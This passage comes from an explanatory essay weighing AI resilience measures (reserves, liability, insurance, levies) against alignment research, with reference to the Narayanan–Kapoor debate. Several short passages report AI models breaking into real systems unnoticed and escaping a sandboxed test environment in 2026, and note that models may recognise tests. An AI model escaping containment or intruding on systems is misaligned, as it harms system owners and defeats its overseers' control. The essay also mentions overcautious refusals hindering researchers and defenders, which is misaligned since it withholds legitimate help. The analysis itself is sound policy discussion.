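Physical limits and reserves change the least of these measures because they work the same way whichever model is in control. But each protects only the service it belongs to, and companies will probably connect more capable models to more kinds of equipment. Each new connection needs its own limit, which is cheapest to install before the AI takes over the controls.

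## Where do these measures compete with alignment and technical robustness?

Safeguards that limit the harm from AI failures can compete for money with alignment research, even when the two work well together. Suppose AI failures cost a group of towns 100 a year on average. Better alignment would make failures half as frequent, and reserves and dose limits on every pump would make each failure half as harmful. Either programme alone saves 50 a year, but once the towns have one, the other saves only 25, because only 50 of harm is left to halve. If each programme costs 30 a year, buying one leaves the towns 20 better off, while buying both leaves them only 15 better off.

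### The case for shifting effort towards adaptation

Bernardi and colleagues expect controls on AI models to weaken as capable models spread. In 2020, the computing needed to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. A rule for every model above a fixed level of ability would therefore apply to more developers each year, including smaller ones and perhaps eventually individuals. A rule for only the most capable models at any given time is easier to enforce, but it stops covering a dangerous model once more capable ones appear.

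Safeguards built into models also fail. Some developers leave them out, small teams with a model's files can remove the safeguards cheaply, and thieves can steal the files. Safeguards that work can block good uses. A model that refuses questions about viruses may hinder a student or a vaccine researcher as well as a terrorist.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model often lacks the context to identify harmful requests. An attacker might ask it to summarise an employee's public posts, and later to write that person a persuasive email. Neither request is malicious by itself, and the plan that connects them exists only in the attacker's software. They therefore prefer defences where the attack arrives, such as spam filters, browser warnings and staff training. They think these defences,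 along with hardened infrastructure, should also be the main protection against misaligned AI.

They want governments to put resilience first and to reject *nonproliferation*, meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. A single leaked model or cheaper training method could defeat such a policy. These limits would also leave more products dependent on the same few models, so a single flaw could affect them all.

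In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson favoured treating AI as abnormal enough to justify restricting what companies sell. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. Restrictions would therefore provide only that much delay, which defenders should use to prepare. Their estimate assumes that companies keep releasing their best models. If developers hold them back, as staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing in November 2026, the delay could be longer.

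### What the critics say

The best-known critics are at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to improve much faster. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* accepts that monitoring and other outside controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability, partly because they gain time, but argues that they will fail against AI far beyond that level. It compares the problem to espionage. An ordinary company can protect itself with good passwords because its spam filter isn't working against it. An intelligence agency must also make sure that its own employees aren't working for the enemy, and alignment is the equivalent for AI.

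The critics also object to Narayanan and Kapoor calling catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research could find out. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast it with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes from an unknowable future. But forecasters disagree about nuclear war too, and on the forecasting site Metaculus the middle half of estimates for one before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. In early March 2020, predicting a global coronavirus pandemic still required unproven assumptions, yet waiting for proof was a mistake. The critics are right that not knowing whether a danger exists is no reason to plan as if it didn't. But Narayanan and Kapoor do want more research on AI risks. They mainly oppose restricting people's freedom based on probabilities that nobody can justify.

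*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) replies that the critique mostly fails to address the argument it defends. That argument doesn't require AI to stay weak. Many limits on what an AI system can do are external, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. The guide adds that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

The test break-ins of 2026 make that last claim look too confident. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected that a system that behaved badly in pursuit of a task would fail in a low-stakes setting first, and would immediately be shut down and redesigned. Some of Anthropic's models broke into real systems months before anyone noticed, and OpenAI's models escaped from a correctly configured environment. But outside defences of the sort Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as PyPI's security systems and the maintainer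 who refused the malicious code, also helped to keep the harm small.

*AI is not normal technology* makes a different criticism, accepting much of the policy but not the reason for it. It argues that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that AI is still not a normal technology, and that this makes strong defences more urgent.

### What if some failures allow no recovery?

Resilience depends on someone surviving to recover. The AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy told Canadian MPs that the most important thing was to stop the development of dangerous superintelligent AI altogether, according to openparliament.ca. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that people would get only one try supports the same conclusion. Bernardi and colleagues accept part of this concern. They warn that some harms could become permanent if left unchecked even briefly, and note that society took decades to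 act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

Suppose adaptation halves the harm from recoverable failures but does nothing about unrecoverable ones, while the same money spent on alignment reduces both by 20%. Adaptation is then the better use of the money as long as unrecoverable failures make up less than 60% of the expected harm. If an unrecoverable failure would be 1,000 times as bad as a year of recoverable ones, it reaches that share at a yearly probability of 0.15%. Two people who agree about everything else could therefore make different choices, with one funding adaptation because they put the probability at 0.1% and the other funding alignment because they put it at 0.2%.

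Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations like this because estimates of AI risk often differ by orders of magnitude. Their objection is reasonable, but governments still have to decide how to divide their spending. Under the assumptions above, a government that spends everything on adaptation is acting as if the probability were below 0.15%.

Much of the dispute comes down to three questions of fact:

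| Question | Resilience first | Prevention first |
|---|---|---|
| How fast will AI progress? | Building, testing and adoption slow its effects, even if AI improves itself | Progress speeds up sharply once AI automates AI research |
| Can people detect misalignment? | Deception is an engineering problem, and defenders can examine a model's internals | A far more capable model could hide its aims |
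| Can people recover from a failure? | Layers of defence outside the AI limit the damage | Those layers eventually fail, perhaps for good |

The two sides agree on more than the table shows. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan, Kapoor and three members of the AI Futures Project wrote that alignment is unsolved and that tests often fail to detect misalignment. They concluded that nobody should rely on alignment as the last or only defence, and that current AI should not control critical systems autonomously.

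The three forecasters disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about when to expect "strong AGI", AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best people but faster and more cheaply. The forecasters' median dates for it were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, but agreed that their view would have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI were in use within a decade.

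The evidence on speed is mixed. In an August 2026 essay listed in *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor used two case studies to argue that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Three months later, evaluators at METR reported that abilities relevant to such research were improving rapidly. All experience with recovery so far comes from systems that people could still switch off.

### Money and skilled staff

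Nobody has a reliable total for spending on these measures or on alignment and technical robustness. Developers rarely publish what they spend on alignment, and a utility that builds a water tank doesn't record it as AI safety spending. A rough comparison is possible for one funder, the UK AI Security Institute, which launched a fund for alignment research with £15 million in 2025 and offered up to £4 million in seed grants for protecting societal systems. In climate policy, adaptation receives 27% of total finance, according to an OECD estimate that Bernardi and colleagues cite. Neither example establishes what the right share would be for AI.

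Money also moves less freely between these measures and alignment work than the debate suggests. A water company that decides against a standby pump will not send the savings to an alignment laboratory. The two compete where one organisation pays for both, such as a foundation, a government institute or a developer's safety department. At OpenAI, for instance, the new monitoring uses computing power, and the move to safer environments held up alignment research for a time.

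These measures can compete with alignment work for staff inside an AI developer. A developer may have only a few engineers who understand both model training and computer security, and if they spend a month rebuilding test environments, they can't spend that month checking how the next model was trained. A town that hires a plant operator is unlikely to take anyone away from alignment research, because hardly anyone could do both jobs.

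### Political attention

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues for addressing more urgent harms from AI before existential ones, especially while researchers' resources are limited. Others worry that politicians who have funded backup plans will feel they have dealt with AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor think political incentives in the United States currently favour restrictions over resilience. A president can often restrict companies without Congress, and the burden falls on the firms that create the risk. Resilience needs legislation, budgets and cooperation among many agencies. But by May 2026 the federal government had not taken concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and legal protection for safety researchers. A general lack of follow-through may therefore hinder both approaches more than competition between them does.

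Some policies conflict directly. Publishing a model's files gives small organisations tools to defend themselves, but nobody can recall the files afterwards. Licensing a few developers makes them easier to supervise, but concentrates the market. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the open models they favour could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing openness cautiously and being ready to change course. Early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers do not create this conflict.

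### Design conflicts

A cautious override reduces performance. In Bansal's simulations, a simple LiDAR safety layer usually stopped the car even when the obstacle was beside the lane and posed no danger. A company will be tempted to loosen such an override, just as it would be if a plant kept shutting down, and a more robust controller reduces that temptation.

Alignment can also require access that isolation would block. To judge whether a request is malicious, a model needs information about who is asking and why, which a user's search history or messages might provide. But security engineers prefer *least privilege*, which gives each program only the access its task requires. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, giving a model access to personal data creates a new way for that data to leak. A separate program could examine the data and send the model only a yes or no, but that program would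 also need protection.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can weaken defenders as well. A model that won't look for flaws in the software that runs water pumps won't help the utility's own staff find them, while a determined attacker may build a tool that will. Developers can give vetted defenders a less restricted version, but small utilities, which need the help most, are probably the least likely to apply for one.

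Isolation can also make misalignment harder to find. A sealed network with fictional companies is a safe place to test a hacking agent, but makes the test easier for the model to recognise. Making the test more realistic without opening the network requires the extra work of building convincing copies of websites and services.

### Does protection encourage people to take more risks?

Companies could also use safeguards to justify riskier deployment, a form of *risk compensation*, which means taking more risk because one feels better protected. This may cancel only part of the benefit. If containment cuts the harm from each failure by 60% and a company responds by deploying twice as many AI systems, total harm still falls by 20%. It rises only if the company deploys more than 2.5 times as many.

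Road safety has the longest record of research on whether protective measures make people less careful. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman cited engineering studies estimating that US road deaths would have been 20% higher without mandatory safety devices. His analysis of accident statistics suggested that changes in driving had offset virtually all of this benefit, and that some drivers' lives had been saved at the expense of pedestrians. But a comparison over time can't easily separate the effect of new rules from everything else that changed. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) instead compared seat-belt use and deaths across US states as the states introduced belt laws. They found that belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had estimated, and saw no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly.

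Anti-lock brakes did worse than seat belts. In a three-year study of a Munich taxi fleet, Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) found that taxis with these brakes had about as many accidents as otherwise similar taxis without them. A much larger US government analysis by Kahane and Dang (2009) found that the brakes reduced cars' involvement in crashes by about 6%, but had almost no net effect on fatal crashes. One plausible reason they did worse than seat belts is that drivers can use better brakes to go faster, while a seat belt helps only in a crash.

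If that is right, an AI monitor that lets a company run its agents with less supervision is more like the brakes, and a town's reserve tank is more like the belt. The comparison may also understate the problem, because a driver who takes more risks might die in a crash, while most of the harm from an AI company's risks could fall on other people, like the pedestrians in Peltzman's analysis.

Climate research offers a test of the political concern, because many people feared that talking about adaptation would weaken support for cutting emissions. *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship* (Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash, 2018) describes a survey experiment in which 2,000 Americans read versions of an article about a proposed petrol tax. Some versions mentioned the costs of adapting to climate change, while the control version warned only of catastrophe. Mentioning the costs slightly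 increased support for the tax. The effect was larger when the article gave a figure of $500 a year in extra electricity costs, according to The Conversation's *Don't be afraid to talk about the costs*. However, people might respond differently to being told that adaptation will keep them safe.

Other experiments presented adaptation more favourably. Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, described an irrigation technology as a way to either improve efficiency, cut emissions or cope with drought. Political moderates who read the drought version became more supportive of subsidising the technology. A second experiment didn't replicate this, but neither experiment found that discussing adaptation reduced support for cutting emissions.

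Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025), in *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, randomly assigned 513 Norwegian farmers to watch no video or one of two videos about cover crops, which protect the soil. The video about adapting to climate change increased support for a national policy to cut farm emissions, but the one about reducing emissions had no significant effect. The researchers then checked subsidy applications and found that neither video had led more farmers to plant cover crops.

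A cheap technical fix might be more tempting than adaptation. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, told some of their 2,284 American participants about cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, and gave the others a text about ordinary climate measures or an unrelated topic. Learning about the fix made no meaningful difference to donations, clicks on petitions, support for a carbon tax or intentions to cut emissions. The study was large enough to detect an effect that explained about 1% of the variation in responses, but participants could donate at most 45 pence. Merk and Wagner's experiment with about 340,000 people on Facebook also found little effect in either direction, except with extreme messengers and framings.

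Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo cite one contrary study, in which reading about such technology reduced support for cutting emissions. Overall, though, people don't seem to lose interest in prevention when they hear about a second line of defence.

This is weaker evidence about companies and ministers, who decide on budgets and may gain from delay. In a climate game that Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe, players acting as policymakers somewhat expected citizens to reduce their efforts, but players acting as citizens did not. *Beyond 'doing both'*, an article about removing carbon dioxide from the air, warns that saying "we need to do both" does little to stop carbon removal from delaying emission cuts unless people explain what doing both means in practice. An AI developer could do this by listing the alignment tests that a model must pass before release, however good its containment is.

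The hacking tests of 2026 are the closest example from AI itself, because developers switched off the models' usual safeguards and relied on isolation instead. When the isolation failed, nothing else blocked the attacks.

### Who pays?

Narayanan and Kapoor see it as an advantage that resilience "does not impose costs on AI companies". But schools, hospitals or utilities will often have to pay instead. San Francisco's emergency dispatchers, for example, spent hours on the phone because of robotaxis that the city didn't own. Jackson compares the net benefits of AI between countries and deliberately sets aside who gains and who loses within each country.

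This split can prevent worthwhile repairs. Suppose retraining the dosing controller would cost its vendor $2 million and save the towns $10 million in expected harm. If the vendor pays for only a tenth of any harm, retraining saves it $1 million, so it has no financial reason to act. If it pays for all of the harm, it saves $10 million and will retrain the controller.

*Liability*, the legal duty to pay for harm, can change the vendor's incentives in this way. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI, and doesn't require the injured person to prove negligence. But only individuals can claim compensation under it. A resident with burns could seek compensation from the vendor, but the utility couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of flushing the pipes.

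Narayanan and Kapoor note two weaknesses of liability: the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful technology, and it can be hard to establish what caused the harm. After an overdose, for example, the vendor may blame a stuck probe and the utility may blame the controller. Liability also gives a company too little reason to prevent the largest accidents, because the damage can exceed what the company is able to pay. A vendor worth $500 million that causes $10 billion of damage can cover at most 5% of it, and there would be no lawsuit after a failure that nobody recovers from.

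If the vendor had to pay for everything, the utility would have less reason to keep its reserve tank full, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. One answer is to reduce the utility's compensation if it neglected basic precautions.

Insurers could reward precautions directly, by charging less to cover a plant with physical dose limits or refusing to cover one without them. But to set a price they need a record of past losses, which hardly exists for AI. They also need claims not to arrive all at once, and one faulty update could produce claims from all fifty towns on the same day. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from company policies.

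US nuclear reactor owners share losses too large for one company. Each owner buys its own insurance, and after a major accident all the owners contribute to a shared pool, worth about $16 billion in total. This gives every owner a stake in the others' safety. The law also caps the industry's liability, so the public bears much of the risk of losses above the cap.

Governments could use a levy on AI developers to pay for preparations before an accident, such as spare equipment and training for small utilities. A levy of 0.1% on AI sales of $100 billion would raise $100 million a year, more than the smaller resilience commitments by AI companies and the UK institute combined. A flat levy gives developers no reason to make their systems safer, but a rate that rises with the number of known incidents would penalise developers that look for incidents. Anthropic found its fourth break-in only because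 it searched its records again. Governments could therefore charge less for incidents that developers report themselves than for those that others discover.
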